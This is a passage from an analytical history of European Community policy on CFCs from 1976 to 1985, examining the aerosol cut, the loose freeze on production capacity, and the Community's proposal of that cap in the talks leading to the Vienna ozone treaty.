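| Belgium | 51 | 73% | 50% | 28% |
| Denmark | 13 | 76% | 55% | 40% |

The contrast between the Netherlands and France is partly due to the types of product each country made. In 1977 household products and insecticides, many of which worked well with hydrocarbons, made up 71 per cent of Dutch production. Personal products made up 66 per cent of French production, and France filled well over 100 million cans of perfume and cologne a year. But the Dutch product mix was much the same in 1976, when most Dutch cans still used CFCs. The Dutch may have then switched quickly partly because their government had been considering controls for several years.

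The share of British aerosol cans containing CFCs hardly changed, while total production rose to 563 million cans in 1978. If the 1979 share also applied in 1978, Britain filled about 383 million CFC cans that year, up from 356 million in 1976. British companies could still have reduced their CFC tonnage by using blends, but not by making fewer CFC cans.

Across the Community, the decline ended soon after the deadline. Sales fell by only 3.8 per cent in 1982 and then rose slightly for two years. Companies still had technical options, since Dutch producers had already reduced CFCs to about one can in ten. In January 1989 the minister Virginia Bottomley told Parliament that the British aerosol industry expected to phase out non-essential CFC propellants by the end of that year (Hansard 1989).

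The decline more likely halted because governments had stopped asking for further cuts. In October 1981 the European Commission proposed only that aerosol use not rise above the 1981 level, and in June 1982 it advised against changing the Community's cautious policy. Forecasts of ozone loss had also fallen by then. Makers of toiletries, who faced the hardest conversions, had little reason to go further. This timing is some of the better evidence that government demands influenced the industry, although rising conversion costs could also have slowed the decline.

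### National agreements and national results

The Council of the European Communities let each government choose between a law and an agreement with its industry. The evidence is clearest for West Germany and Britain, which both chose agreements with industry. German officials secured a voluntary commitment from industry before the Community had any binding rule. British ministers negotiated with the trade associations in 1979 and still preferred this approach ten years later, when the British phase-out of CFC propellants was also voluntary.

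Dutch policy is less clear. In a 1978 press release, *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15*, the US EPA wrote that the Netherlands required labels on aerosols containing CFCs. But the Dutch government had suspended a labelling plan, so it is uncertain whether shoppers were seeing such labels. Even if they were, the labels would have discouraged the use of CFCs without limiting it.

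The Commission announced in 1982 that industry had met the target "for the Community as a whole", but the Decision required a 30 per cent cut in every member state. If each country's share of CFC use in 1976 matched its share of CFC cans, and Dutch tonnage fell by about 84 per cent, in line with the number of Dutch CFC cans, the other countries would have needed an average cut of only 31 per cent to produce the Community's 34.4 per cent. Some could easily have fallen short of 30. This calculation is crude, and it probably overstates the Dutch contribution because household sprays tended to contain less CFC.

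Better national figures might have settled the matter, but the Council had deleted the requirement to supply them. In March 1988 a British MP asked for CFC sales in the United Kingdom in each year since 1975. The minister Colin Moynihan replied that separate British figures were not available since the Community had taken collective action in 1980 (Hansard, 1988). Britain filled more aerosol cans than any other country in Europe, but it had no published figure that anyone could use to check its compliance.

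### Growth in other uses and exports

The European Commission's published sales figures show why the aerosol cut reduced total production by much less than the aerosol figures suggest, even if every country complied.

| CFC-11 and CFC-12, tonnes | 1976 | 1981 | 1984 | Change, 1976–84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerosols | 176,914 | 116,139 | 114,657 | −62,257 |
| Foam plastics | 42,154 | 64,067 | 69,445 | +27,291 |
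| Refrigeration | 20,773 | 21,451 | 23,064 | +2,291 |
| Solvents and other uses | 4,178 | 8,108 | 10,563 | +6,385 |
| Exports outside the Community | 83,578 | 88,243 | 103,420 | +19,842 |
| Total sales, including exports | 327,597 | 298,008 | 321,149 | −6,448 |
| Production, including imports | 326,433 | 300,144 | 322,209 | −4,224 |

Between 1976 and 1981, sales for uses other than aerosols rose from 67,105 to 93,626 tonnes, almost entirely because of foam and solvents. This increase offset 44 per cent of the fall in aerosol sales, and higher exports offset another 8 per cent. Production fell by only 8.1 per cent. By 1984, other uses and exports had together grown by 55,809 tonnes, about 90 per cent of the reduction in aerosols, and production was only 1.3 per cent lower than in 1976.

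The aerosol cut may still have kept total CFC production lower than it would otherwise have been, because foam makers might have bought just as much CFC without it. Kendall and colleagues had forecast in 1978 that output of rigid foam would grow by about 8 per cent a year, partly because builders wanted better insulation, and output of flexible foam by about 3 per cent. CFC sales for foam actually grew by 8.7 per cent a year from 1976 to 1981. Growth above the forecast might mean that CFC producers with idle plants were looking for new customers, but rising energy costs could also explain it.

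The same uncertainty applies to exports. The producers did not report how foreign buyers used the gases, so some of the extra tonnes may have gone into aerosols in other countries. Those aerosols would have harmed the ozone layer as much as aerosols used in the Community.

Sales of CFC-113 and CFC-114, which the Decision did not cover, grew faster still. Their production rose from 23,524 tonnes in 1976 to 53,568 in 1984, mainly because electronics and engineering firms wanted CFC-113 for cleaning. The Community's production of all four CFCs combined was about 7 per cent higher in 1984 than in 1976. In the recitals to *Council Regulation (EEC) No 594/91* (1991), the Council of the European Communities described the controls of 1980 and 1982 as "of limited effect" and noted that they covered only two substances.

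In 1982 the Commission described a "serious increase" in uses other than aerosols. The *Council Decision of 15 November 1982 on the consolidation of precautionary measures* (Council of the European Communities, 1982) provided for cooperation to reduce emissions from foam, refrigeration and solvents. Researchers studied using activated carbon to capture CFC from the air of foam factories, and by 1985 the Commission had distributed codes of practice to all three sectors. These measures could reduce waste and leaks, but they did not limit sales. In a paper for the UN treaty talks, the European Community (1985) objected that restricting aerosols alone allowed production and other uses to grow.

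The production figures understate the immediate benefit to the atmosphere, because rigid foam releases its gas much more slowly than a spray can. Moving a tonne of CFC sales from aerosols to rigid foam reduced emissions in the short term, even when factories made the same amount. Growth in flexible foam brought no such benefit, and the gas in rigid foam would still escape eventually unless someone recovered or destroyed it.

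## The freeze on production capacity and the room it left

The growth in foam, solvents and exports needed no new factories. In 1984 European producers made 322,209 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12, about 1 per cent less than in 1976. The 1980 Decision's freeze on production capacity would have allowed them to make almost 50 per cent more.

### How the Council reached 480,000 tonnes

Governments had a duty from March 1980 to prevent any increase in production capacity, but the term had no legal definition until 15 November 1982. The Council of the European Communities then defined a plant's capacity as the most it could make in 24 hours of continuous running, multiplied by the average number of days a year it could operate safely with normal maintenance. The Council put the total for all ten Community producers at 480,000 tonnes a year and told governments to apply the freeze on the basis of this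 "reference figure".

The average was 332 days, which left 33 for maintenance and other stoppages. Dividing 480,000 by 332 gives 1,446 tonnes a day for the whole Community, so each extra day in the average added that much to the total. An average of 300 days would have given about 434,000 tonnes, and a full 365 days about 528,000. The choice of 332 looks reasonable. For comparison, UNEP's *A Review of Government Responses to Governing Council Decision 8/7B and 9/13B* (1982), a summary of questionnaire replies, includes a Romanian figure of 333 days for making two other chlorine compounds.

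The figure of 332 days was a weighted mean, in which large plants presumably counted for more than small ones. For example, if one plant makes 300 tonnes a day and can run for 340 days, and another makes 100 tonnes a day and can run for 308, the simple average is 324 days, but the average weighted by daily output is 332. Multiplying 332 by the combined daily output of 400 tonnes gives 132,800 tonnes, the same total as calculating each plant separately, so this kind of weighting does not inflate the result.

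The daily rate was the more generous part of the formula. The Council counted every running day at a plant's full rate, which a plant reaches when its owner has enough raw material and enough buyers. The Council also did not specify the ratio of CFC-11 to CFC-12, although Kendall and colleagues had warned that a plant's capacity varied with it. A company could therefore calculate different capacities for the same equipment by assuming different ratios.

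The Council counted every production line that made the two gases on 26 March 1980, "either exclusively or on a seasonal basis". The Commission's draft had referred to a "campaign basis", the industry's term for making a batch of one compound and then switching the equipment to another. Companies can do that at any time of year, so "seasonal" was an imprecise substitute, though the Council probably meant the same thing.

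Counting such lines could raise the Community total considerably, though the effect was probably modest because most CFC-11 and CFC-12 came from specialised units that ran day and night. For example, a line that can make 50 tonnes of CFC-12 a day but spends two thirds of its running time on CFC-113 would make at most about 5,500 tonnes of CFC-12 a year. On a plain reading of the Council's wording, which makes no deduction for the time spent on other products, the line would count for 16,600 tonnes. There was good reason to count it in full, since its owner could switch it to CFC-12 for the whole year.

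In July 1981 UNEP had suggested a wider definition, asking governments to include all lines "capable of producing" CFC-11 or CFC-12, whatever those lines were making at the time. Under the Council's narrower wording, a company could build a new multi-purpose line for CFC-113, and the line would count towards its capacity only when the company began making CFC-11 or CFC-12 there.

The Council's figure of 480,000 tonnes for just two CFCs was well above the only earlier estimate, in which Kendall and colleagues had put capacity for all CFCs at about 422,000 tonnes in 1978. The difference could reflect the Council's definition, the imprecision of the consultants' estimates or an increase in actual capacity before March 1980. The published documents do not show which explanation is correct.

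Even the lower estimate would have put the cap well above actual output. Subtracting the 24,000 tonnes of CFC-113 and CFC-114 that producers made in 1977 leaves roughly 398,000 tonnes for CFC-11 and CFC-12. Producers could have raised their 1980 output by about 35 per cent before reaching that level. The definition may have added to the room available, but most of it came from freezing capacity in an industry that already had more than it used.

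### Who supplied the plant data

The companies almost certainly supplied the figures behind the 480,000 tonnes, since only they knew their plants' daily rates and maintenance schedules. The industry was already providing the annual production figures through its technical committee and independent accountants, and the consultants' 1978 capacity estimates had come from trade publications and industry sources. Neither the Commission nor the Council named a source for the 480,000 tonnes. The Council wrote only that the total "has been calculated for the Community as a whole".

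Companies had an interest in a high figure, because it would give them more room to expand. This is a reason to treat the figure with caution, though it doesn't show that they exaggerated. The published documents describe no plant inspections, and outsiders had very little to check the total against.

Governments could not or would not break the Community's capacity down by country. When UNEP asked for capacity data in 1981, Britain gave the Community total of 480,000 tonnes and said that Community rules protecting commercial interests prevented it from giving national figures. West Germany, which had the largest capacity by the consultants' estimates, said it had no capacity data to offer because of competition rules. Italy acknowledged the request but sent no data. France and the Netherlands, the other two producing countries, do not appear among the twenty replies that UNEP summarised.

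This made the freeze difficult to enforce. The 1980 Decision required each member state to prevent industry on its territory from increasing capacity, but the reference figure covered the Community as a whole. If a French company had enlarged a plant while a German one closed a line, the total might have stayed the same even though France had broken the rule. The secrecy lasted for years. In December 1987 a British MP asked for Britain's annual CFC production and an estimate of its capacity in 1990, and the minister replied that production figures for individual member states were not available (Hansard (1987)).

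The Council also required member states to help the Commission gather information on the "production and use" of CFC-11 and CFC-12, but did not mention capacity. The Commission's reports of 1983 and 1985 therefore give production and sales for each year but no new capacity figure, so readers could not tell whether capacity was still 480,000 tonnes.

### Production and spare capacity, 1976 to 1984

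The production figures below come from the producers' returns, as published by the European Commission. Utilisation is production as a share of 480,000 tonnes. Headroom is the percentage by which production could have grown before reaching that level.

| Year | Production, tonnes | Utilisation | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 326,433 | 68% | 47% |
| 1977 | 319,107 | 66% | 50% |
| 1978 | 307,033 | 64% | 56% |
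| 1979 | 304,238 | 63% | 58% |
| 1980 | 295,718 | 62% | 62% |
| 1981 | 300,144 | 63% | 60% |
| 1982 | 288,979 | 60% | 66% |
| 1983 | 310,193 | 65% | 55% |
| 1984 | 322,209 | 67% | 49% |

These percentages are slightly approximate. The production figures include small quantities that producers imported, which makes utilisation look a little too high. The percentages for years before 1980 are calculated as if capacity was already 480,000 tonnes. From 1981 the returns also cover Greece. Kendall and colleagues had reported that some Community producers owned or part-owned fluorocarbon operations there. If the Council's ten producers were the same ten companies that the consultants had listed before Greece joined, the production figures would include any Greek output, but the capacity total would leave out Greek capacity.

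None of this comes close to accounting for the gap between capacity and output. In 1980 producers left 184,282 tonnes of capacity unused, more than all the CFC-11 and CFC-12 that the Community's aerosol companies had bought in 1976. At the full daily rate, they could have made their 1980 output in about 205 days. The highest annual output they reported was 326,433 tonnes, in 1976, and the OECD's less reliable estimate for 1974 was lower. The Council had set the reference figure 47 per cent above the 1976 output.

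Officials knew about the spare capacity before they settled on a figure for the cap. In October 1978 the consultants had advised the Commission that producers were unlikely to have any immediate problem complying with a freeze, because sales were already falling. In June 1980, less than three months after the Council adopted the Decision, the Commission wrote that "an excess of production capacity relative to demand has existed for some years". It was explaining why producers imported so little, and did not discuss what the excess meant for the freeze.

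The freeze capped production capacity, so the Community's rules allowed output to rise. Output of the two gases was 26,491 tonnes, or 9 per cent, higher in 1984 than in 1980. UNEP's *Towards an Ozone Convention* (1981), a background paper for the first treaty talks, had made the freeze sound stricter, describing it as an agreement "not to increase production". Delegates who relied on that description would have expected output to stay at or below its 1980 level.

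### How long before the cap would bind

A slack cap can become binding if output grows, and the waiting time is easy to calculate. Let Q be current output, C the cap and g the yearly growth rate. After one year output is Q(1 + g), after two years it is Q(1 + g)², and after t years it is Q(1 + g)^t. The cap binds when output reaches it:

Q(1 + g)^t = C

Dividing both sides by Q and taking logarithms gives:

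t = ln(C/Q) / ln(1 + g)

The cap of 480,000 tonnes was 1.49 times the 1984 output of 322,209 tonnes. If output had grown by 3 per cent a year, it would have reached the cap after about 13.5 years (ln 1.49 ÷ ln 1.03), around 1998.

In practice the cap would probably have started to limit output somewhat earlier, because plants break down, demand varies over the year and one company may be at full capacity while another has idle lines. The table therefore also shows how long output would take to reach 90 per cent of the cap, an arbitrary level chosen for illustration.

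| Growth in output per year | Years from 1984 to 90% of the cap | Years from 1984 to the full cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29.5 | 40.1 |
| 2% | 14.8 | 20.1 |
| 3% | 9.9 | 13.5 |
| 5% | 6.0 | 8.2 |
| 10% | 3.1 | 4.2 |

How soon producers would have reached the cap depends heavily on the growth rate assumed. Production rose by an average of 2.2 per cent a year between 1980 and 1984, and at that rate it would have taken more than 18 years to reach the limit. Between 1982 and 1984, as output recovered from its lowest point, production rose by 5.6 per cent a year, a rate that would have reached the limit in a little over seven years. Nothing in the Community's figures since 1976 pointed to a return to the 10 per cent growth of the early 1970s, though ministers who expected one could reasonably have thought the freeze would soon limit production.

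The exact level of the cap made a limited difference. At 3 per cent annual growth, production would reach 480,000 tonnes about six years after it reached 398,000, the rough alternative. A cap that limited production immediately in 1984 would have had to be a third lower than the reference figure, and companies would have had to dismantle working plants or take them out of service.

### What the freeze did while it was slack

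From the start, the freeze did prohibit a company from adding a production line that raised its country's capacity to make CFC-11 or CFC-12, even if it had found new customers or a cheaper process. That could be a substantial restriction in a growing industry, because companies usually build plants in anticipation of demand. But the CFC industry was using little more than 60 per cent of its capacity, so few companies would have wanted to add more anyway.

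Individual companies could still have been short of capacity, because the Community figure is an average. But CFC producers regularly bought from one another to cover shortfalls. A company whose plant was full could buy extra tonnes from a rival with spare capacity, so it need not have lost sales because of the freeze, though it would have earned less on the gas it bought in.

Producers were free to increase output at their existing plants. Many sites had several units, and a producer could shut one down when demand was weak and restart it when demand recovered. Neither Decision required permission for this or limited how much a restarted unit could make. Spare capacity also gave producers a reason to look for sales. Kendall and colleagues attributed the strong competition in home and export markets partly to over-capacity and partly to the prospect of regulation, which had pushed producers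 towards uses such as refrigeration that they expected governments not to regulate.

Under the definition, raising an existing plant's daily production rate or reducing the time it normally needed for maintenance counted as an increase in capacity. A plant that could run for 345 days a year instead of 332 would have gained almost 4 per cent. An outsider would have been unlikely to notice such a change, and the Council did not say whether a company could offset it by closing capacity elsewhere.

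The Council also did not say what should happen to the reference figure when a company permanently closed a production line. If the company lost the right to rebuild that capacity, the freeze gave it a reason to keep old equipment in place. Another company might claim the vacant share if the total stayed at 480,000 tonnes regardless. Companies had so much idle plant in the early 1980s that they did not need to settle the question, but it would have mattered more as production approached the cap.

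### Imports and the uncovered gases

Neither Decision limited imports. This made little difference at first, because European producers had plenty of gas to sell and normally imported it only when a plant was in difficulty. Once the cap began to limit supply, however, buyers who could not get enough from European plants could have turned to foreign ones. Community companies could also have expanded abroad, because the freeze applied only to industry within the member states. Some of these companies already had interests in plants in Spain, which had not yet joined the Community.

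The freeze also left out CFC-113 and CFC-114, a more immediate omission. Their combined output more than doubled between 1976 and 1984, growing by an average of 10.8 per cent a year, and exports rose even faster, from 5,183 to 12,873 tonnes. Producers made the two compounds by a process much like the one for CFC-11 and CFC-12, and the freeze did not limit how much capacity they could build for them.

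Britain told UNEP that manufacturers would monitor their own output of CFC-113 and CFC-114 and inform the Commission when it passed "a certain figure". Passing that figure triggered no restriction. The figure may have been 45,000 tonnes, because the Commission reported only that output was "less than 45,000 tonnes" in 1981 and 1982, but published exact figures for 1984, when output was well above that level.

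In its June 1982 report, the European Commission cited an estimate that other chlorine-containing gases, which the Decision did not cover, would increase the eventual ozone loss from CFC-11 and CFC-12 by about a third if released at their current rates. These gases included methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride as well as CFC-113, so European solvent makers were responsible for only part of the increase.

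### The aerosol freeze that ministers dropped

The Commission had proposed a second limit to accompany the definition of capacity. Article 2 of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the consolidation of precautionary measures* (1981) would have barred each member state's industry from using more CFC-11 and CFC-12 in aerosols after 1981 than it had used that year. The 1982 Decision omits the article and the recital that explained it.

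Ministers had asked for something of this kind in June 1981, when they instructed the Commission to draft measures that would consolidate the reduction in aerosols and allow for a greater one. The Council gave no reason for leaving the limit out. Some governments may have thought it unnecessary, because forecasts of ozone loss were falling and CFC sales for aerosols were still declining. Any one government could have blocked it, because the Council again needed unanimity.

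The aerosol limit would not have forced a further cut for the Community as a whole by 1984, because sales stayed slightly below their 1981 level from 1982 to 1984. But by 1984 the gap was only 1.3 per cent, compared with headroom of 49 per cent under the capacity cap. The aerosol limit would also have applied to each country separately, so it could have restrained some countries even while the Community total stayed below its 1981 level.

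The 1980 Decision did not specify whether companies had to maintain the 30 per cent cut after the 1981 deadline. If they did, total aerosol use could still have risen by about 7,700 tonnes from its 1981 level before the reduction fell below 30 per cent. If they did not, the Community no longer had any limit on aerosols, the largest use of the two gases.

The Council made two smaller changes. The Commission's draft had called for statistics on CFCs generally, but the operative article of the 1982 Decision covered only CFC-11 and CFC-12, which left the industry to monitor the faster-growing compounds itself. The Council also moved the next review from the second half of 1983 to no later than 30 June 1983, and the deadline for any new measures from June 1984 to 31 December 1983.

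### What the reviews of 1980 to 1983 changed

On 16 June 1980, the Commission delivered the first review promised in the 1980 Decision. It delivered a second report on 26 May 1981, five weeks before the 30 June deadline for new measures. In that report it recommended keeping the existing rules, improving the data, reducing emissions from uses other than aerosols and supporting international action.

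Environment ministers discussed the second report on 11 June 1981 and, according to Hansard's *Council of Environment Ministers*, invited the Commission to present formal proposals for further precautionary measures from 1982. The Commission did not produce a draft until October 1981, after the deadline had passed, and the Council adopted the 1982 Decision more than 16 months late. By then ministers had clarified the capacity freeze and agreed to cooperate on reducing losses, but they had added no new limit on production or use.

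The European Commission's next review, *Chlorofluocarbons in the environment* (1983), was shorter and arrived on time, dated 31 May. The Commission wrote that the scientific and economic evidence gave no reason to change policy. It described the freeze as a "cap on production capacity" and reported that production had fallen to 288,979 tonnes in 1982, but did not compare production with the cap. On 16 June ministers took note of the report, including its suggestion that a full re-examination could take place by the end of 1985.

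They had some scientific reason to wait. UNEP's coordinating committee now expected CFC-11 and CFC-12 to destroy about 3 to 5 per cent of the ozone layer eventually, down from 5 to 10 per cent in its previous assessment. When modellers allowed for other gases, such as carbon dioxide and methane, they expected little change in total ozone over the next few decades, although ozone would shift between altitudes, which might affect the climate.

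However, the estimate of 3 to 5 per cent ozone loss assumed that companies would keep releasing CFCs at the current rate, and Community law allowed them to release more. In 1982 European producers could have increased their output by 66 per cent without exceeding the capacity cap. If every producer in the world had raised emissions by that much, and ozone loss had risen in proportion, the estimate would have been roughly 5 to 8 per cent. The real relationship was more complicated, and nobody was forecasting such a rapid increase. Still, a review that relied on steady emissions should have included an assessment of whether the cap would keep them steady.

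In November 1985 the Commission again postponed the full re-examination, this time until the second half of 1986. It wanted to wait for a major international assessment of the ozone layer and to coordinate Community policy with the treaty talks. It told ministers that the latest figures showed "the situation continues to be the same as in previous years", and pointed to the 35 per cent reduction in aerosols. The table attached to its report showed that production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 had risen by 11.5 per cent between 1982 and 1984.

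## The capacity cap as a proposal for the world, 1980 to 1985

The freeze on capacity had not limited output in Europe, but it soon became a model for other countries. On 29 April 1980, five weeks after the Community's ministers adopted the 1980 Decision, UNEP's Governing Council recommended that no country add capacity to make CFC-11 and CFC-12. By 1985 the Community was proposing the freeze as the core of a world treaty on CFCs. Another group of countries wanted much deeper cuts in aerosols, and the treaty adopted in Vienna that March contained neither measure.

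### UNEP's recommendation and its search for figures

The Governing Council, in which member governments set UNEP's policy, made two main requests. It asked governments for "significant reductions in use" of the two gases, especially in countries that used a lot of them, and recommended that production capacity "should not be increased". The text, which UNEP (1981) later circulated to its coordinating committee, contained no percentage, baseline or deadline, and the recommendation was not binding. In the preamble, the Council thanked the Community and several governments for limiting capacity and use, and called for precautions to limit global production, but the only limit it recommended for factories was on capacity.

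In May 1981 UNEP's Governing Council set up a working group to draft an ozone convention and asked for data on capacity "on the basis of an agreed definition". UNEP wrote to all governments on 21 July and suggested defining capacity as a full day's output multiplied by the number of days plants could normally run. The Commission used nearly the same words in October when it drafted the Community's definition. By January 1982 UNEP was calling its suggested definition "agreed".

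The request for data largely failed. UNEP's *Background Factual Papers on Current Production Capacity, Use, Emissions, Trade*, written for a 1986 workshop, reports only thirteen responses, "not all of them useful". The January 1982 review lists twenty, three of which only acknowledged the letter. The lower count may include only responses that arrived before the coordinating committee met in October 1981.

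Only three of the twenty contained a capacity figure that included CFC-11 and CFC-12. Brazil reported 17,000 tonnes, Canada reported 32,000 (including a third gas, CFC-22), and Britain gave the Community total of 480,000. The United States, Japan and the Soviet Union are not on the list. Some governments had misunderstood the problem and wrote that "their ozone layer" was in no danger because they did not use CFCs.

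In 1984 UNEP wrote twice more to non-reporting countries that it believed were significant producers, and none replied. Delegates who debated a worldwide capacity cap that autumn therefore did not know the world's capacity. Each country would have had to declare its own capacity, and other governments would have had little to check it against.

### The rival drafts of January 1985

The countries pressing for aerosol cuts became known as the Toronto Group. In 1983 the United States, Canada, the Nordic countries and Switzerland proposed a worldwide ban on non-essential CFC spray cans, according to *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), a student essay that cites the American negotiator Richard Benedick's book of the same title. They argued from their own experience that the alternatives were practical and affordable.

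In October 1984 the working group met in Geneva to consider a draft from five of these countries. Some delegates thought its 80 per cent cut within four years was too fast. UNEP's *Report of the Working Group on Its Work at the First Part* (1984) records that the Community submitted an alternative, and that the Netherlands, one of its own members, submitted another. When the group met again in January 1985, Canada presented a revised text on behalf of six countries, under which each party to the treaty would choose one of four options. The Community proposed a single set of rules modelled on the 1980 Decision. The terms below come from UNEP's *Final Report of the Ad-Hoc Working Group of Legal and Technical Experts* (1985).

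| Proposal | Limit on aerosols | Other limits | Gases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto Group: deep aerosol cut | 80% below the peak year within four years; exports included within six | None | All fully halogenated CFCs |
| Toronto Group: aerosol ban | No non-essential use within four years and no non-essential exports within six | None | The same |
| Toronto Group: aerosol cut with a capacity cap | 70% below the peak year within four years; exports included within six | No capacity above the level when the treaty took effect | The same |
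| Toronto Group: cut in all uses | No separate limit | Total use 20% below the peak year within four years | The same |
| European Community | 30% below 1976 within two years | No increase in capacity; cooperation to reduce losses from foam, refrigeration and solvents | CFC-11 and CFC-12 |

The Community also offered an exemption for developing countries, covering uses that they themselves considered vital.

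The four options were not equivalent for a country that used most of its CFCs in aerosols, although Canada's expert described them as roughly so. In 1976 aerosols took 72.5 per cent of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 sold in the Community, so an 80 per cent cut in aerosols would have removed 58 per cent of total use, compared with 20 per cent under the option that covered all uses. The Commission had good reason to complain that the options differed widely in their effects.

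### The Commission's argument for a cap

On 27 February 1985, less than three weeks before the Vienna conference, the European Commission set out its full case in *Some Observations on the Alternative Control Measures Proposed for Article 2*. It argued from the premise that cutting aerosols alone would only delay growth in total CFC use. Between 1976 and 1983, the main western producers' sales for aerosols had fallen from 432,000 to 212,000 tonnes a year, while their sales for other uses had risen from 318,000 to 433,000, or 4.5 per cent a year. Assuming that other uses would grow more slowly in future, at 3 per cent a year, the Commission calculated that total output would reach 1.8 million tonnes before 2030 even if aerosol use never rose again.

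The arithmetic is correct. The table extends it to other assumptions about aerosols, with all other uses growing by 3 per cent a year from 1983.

| Aerosol sales after 1983 | Year total sales reach 1.8 million tonnes | Total sales in 2033, million tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Grow by 3% a year | 2018 | 2.8 |
| Return to the 1976 level | 2022 | 2.3 |
| Stay at the 1983 level | 2027 | 2.1 |
| Stop completely | 2031 | 1.9 |

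Even ending CFC aerosols completely would have delayed the 1.8 million tonnes by only four years, compared with leaving aerosol use unchanged. But the Commission overstated this when it wrote that the level of aerosol use would make "little material difference" after fifty years. CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, so the tonnes released in the meantime matter too. Ending aerosol use in 1983 would have kept about 9.3 million tonnes out of the air by 2027, more than fourteen years of total sales at the 1983 rate.

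The Commission then argued that rapid growth was the real danger. UNEP's coordinating committee had concluded in October 1984 that total ozone would probably change little over the next few decades unless CFC production rose several-fold. However, models suggested that ozone loss would accelerate sharply once chlorine in the stratosphere became about as abundant as nitrogen oxides. Delegates called this the "chlorine catastrophe", and scientists thought sustained growth in CFC production of about 3 per cent a year could cause it. The Community's expert had told the working group that production would have to increase sevenfold before ozone fell by 3.5 per cent. This is consistent with the committee's scenario, since growth of 3 per cent a year from 1984 to 2050 multiplies output by seven.

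A sevenfold increase was far more than the cap would have allowed. The Commission divided the Community's capacity by its current production and got a factor of 1.55. It wrote that the scientific assessment indicated world capacity could safely rise to the same extent. Multiplying the western producers' 1983 output by 1.55 gives a ceiling of about one million tonnes a year.

This was the weakest step in the argument. The ceiling of 1.55 times current output reflected how much idle plant European companies had, not a level that scientists had identified as safe. If the companies had been using 90 per cent of their capacity, the same method would have given a factor of 1.11. The Commission could reasonably say that 1.55 was well below a several-fold increase, but that was also true of many lower ceilings.

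The factor would also have varied between countries. In UNEP's figures, some non-European producers had even more room than the Community.

| Producer | Capacity, tonnes | Production, tonnes | Utilisation | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Community, 1984 | 480,000 | 322,209 | 67% | 49% |
| Canada, 1984 | 31,400 | 16,400 | 52% | 91% |
| Australia, 1984 | 25,000 | 12,000 | 48% | 108% |
| Brazil, reply to the 1981 request | 17,000 | 12,000 | 71% | 42% |

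Canada's figures may include other CFCs, and its 1984 production figure is an estimate. A freeze on capacity would still have allowed Canadian and Australian factories to roughly double their output, so a worldwide freeze could have allowed more than the Commission's one million tonnes.

The Commission next argued that governments could monitor a limit on producers more easily than one on users, because the world had few CFC producers and many thousands of users. That was a good reason to regulate producers instead of aerosol fillers, but it did not favour a limit on capacity over one on output. The producers already reported their annual production to independent accountants, whereas capacity figures depended on a formula, a maintenance schedule and an assumed mix of products.

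The Commission added that the Community had had no particular problem applying its cap. This was weak evidence that a cap was easy to enforce, because companies with a third of their capacity idle had little reason to exceed it.

A stronger argument was that a limit on total supply would lead to the cheapest reductions. If CFCs became scarce, their price would rise, and the users with the cheapest alternatives would presumably switch first. Officials would not have to decide whether foam mattered more than hairspray. This reasoning is sound for a binding cap, but the Community's cap had not made CFCs scarce. Even a binding cap could be inefficient if it kept production in the wrong factories. A paper in a collection from UNEP (1986) warned that a capacity cap might impose economic costs unless companies could trade permits.

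The Commission misdescribed Community law in one place, where it wrote that the aerosol limit meant CFC use in aerosols in the Community would not rise above the 1981 level. Ministers had left such a rule out of the 1982 Decision, and the draft treaty had none either.

### When the Community would have reached its limit

The Commission conceded that European factories were running at about 65 per cent of capacity, but said the Community "could" reach the limit by 2000 if non-aerosol uses kept growing as they had since 1976 and aerosol sales and exports stayed constant. Community sales figures can be used to check this projection.

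In 1984 producers sold 114,657 tonnes for aerosols, 103,420 for export and 103,072 for all other uses in the Community. Under the Commission's assumptions, only the last figure grows. It would have to rise to 480,000 − 114,657 − 103,420 = 261,923 tonnes, about 2.54 times its 1984 level, before total sales reached the 480,000-tonne limit. These other uses had grown by an average of 5.5 per cent a year since 1976, and at that rate this would have taken a little over 17 years.

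| Growth in other Community uses after 1984 | Exports | Limit reached about |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% a year, the 1976–84 average | Grow by 2.7% a year, as in 1976–84 | 1998 |
| 5.5% a year | Constant | 2001 |
| 4.5% a year, the western producers' 1976–83 average | Constant | 2005 |
| 3.3% a year, the 1981–84 average | Constant | 2013 |
| 3% a year, the rate in the Commission's world projections | Constant | 2016 |

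The Commission's date was therefore reasonable on its own assumptions, and if exports had kept growing, the Community would have reached the limit slightly earlier. But growth in the other uses slowed from 6.9 per cent a year between 1976 and 1981 to less than half that rate over the next three years. The Commission also assumed growth of only 3 per cent a year when it showed how dangerous an aerosol-only treaty would be, but used the faster historical rate when it showed that its own cap would take effect fairly soon. At 3 per cent, the Community would not have reached its limit until about 2016.

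Even if the Community had reached the limit around 2000, its output would first have grown by almost half. On the assumptions that give 2001 as the date, its factories would by then have made about 1.2 million tonnes more than if output had stayed at the 1984 level. The Commission had offered the date as evidence that the cap was a real restriction, but the date also supported critics who said the cap would do nothing for many years.

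### The case against the cap

Critics had objected to the capacity cap since October 1984. Several experts in the working group said that it could count as a remedy for the current risk only if it could help the ozone layer within five years. To reach the limit within five years of 1984, the Community's total output would have had to grow by 8.3 per cent a year, well above any annual rate since 1976.

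In January the American expert said that the cap was so high that irreparable damage might occur before it became binding. The cap was plainly high. The danger of irreparable damage was harder to establish, because the coordinating committee expected no fall in total ozone for decades without sustained growth in CFCs. But those forecasts depended on continued increases in methane and carbon dioxide, which both tend to raise total ozone. Another expert pointed out that scientists had only six or seven years of methane measurements.

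The American expert also warned that once the cap took effect, countries would have to restrict uses that were harder to replace than aerosols. This objection was weaker, because as long as companies still used CFCs in spray cans, countries could cut that use first. The Community replied that countries could make any future cuts in an orderly way.

Canada's expert said that a 2.5 per cent loss of ozone could add five million cases of skin cancer and 10,000 deaths a year. The number of cases looks far too high. By the usual rule of thumb, a loss of that size would increase the more common skin cancers by about 10 per cent, so five million extra cases a year would mean there were already about 50 million a year. The expert may have meant a total over many years, or the minutes may be wrong, but either way the figure is a poor basis for judging the cap.

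Another objection concerned the Community's share of the market. One expert argued in October that a cap would discriminate against countries whose factories were already running near capacity. Suppose two producers can each make 100 tonnes a year. One makes 60 and the other 95, so the first has 39 per cent of the market. If demand rises by 20 per cent, from 155 to 186 tonnes, the busier producer can add only 5 tonnes and the other supplies the remaining 26. The second supplier's share rises to 46 per cent, although it has become no more efficient. If demand keeps growing until both reach capacity, the price rises and both profit from the shortage, while the cap prevents anyone else from building a new factory.

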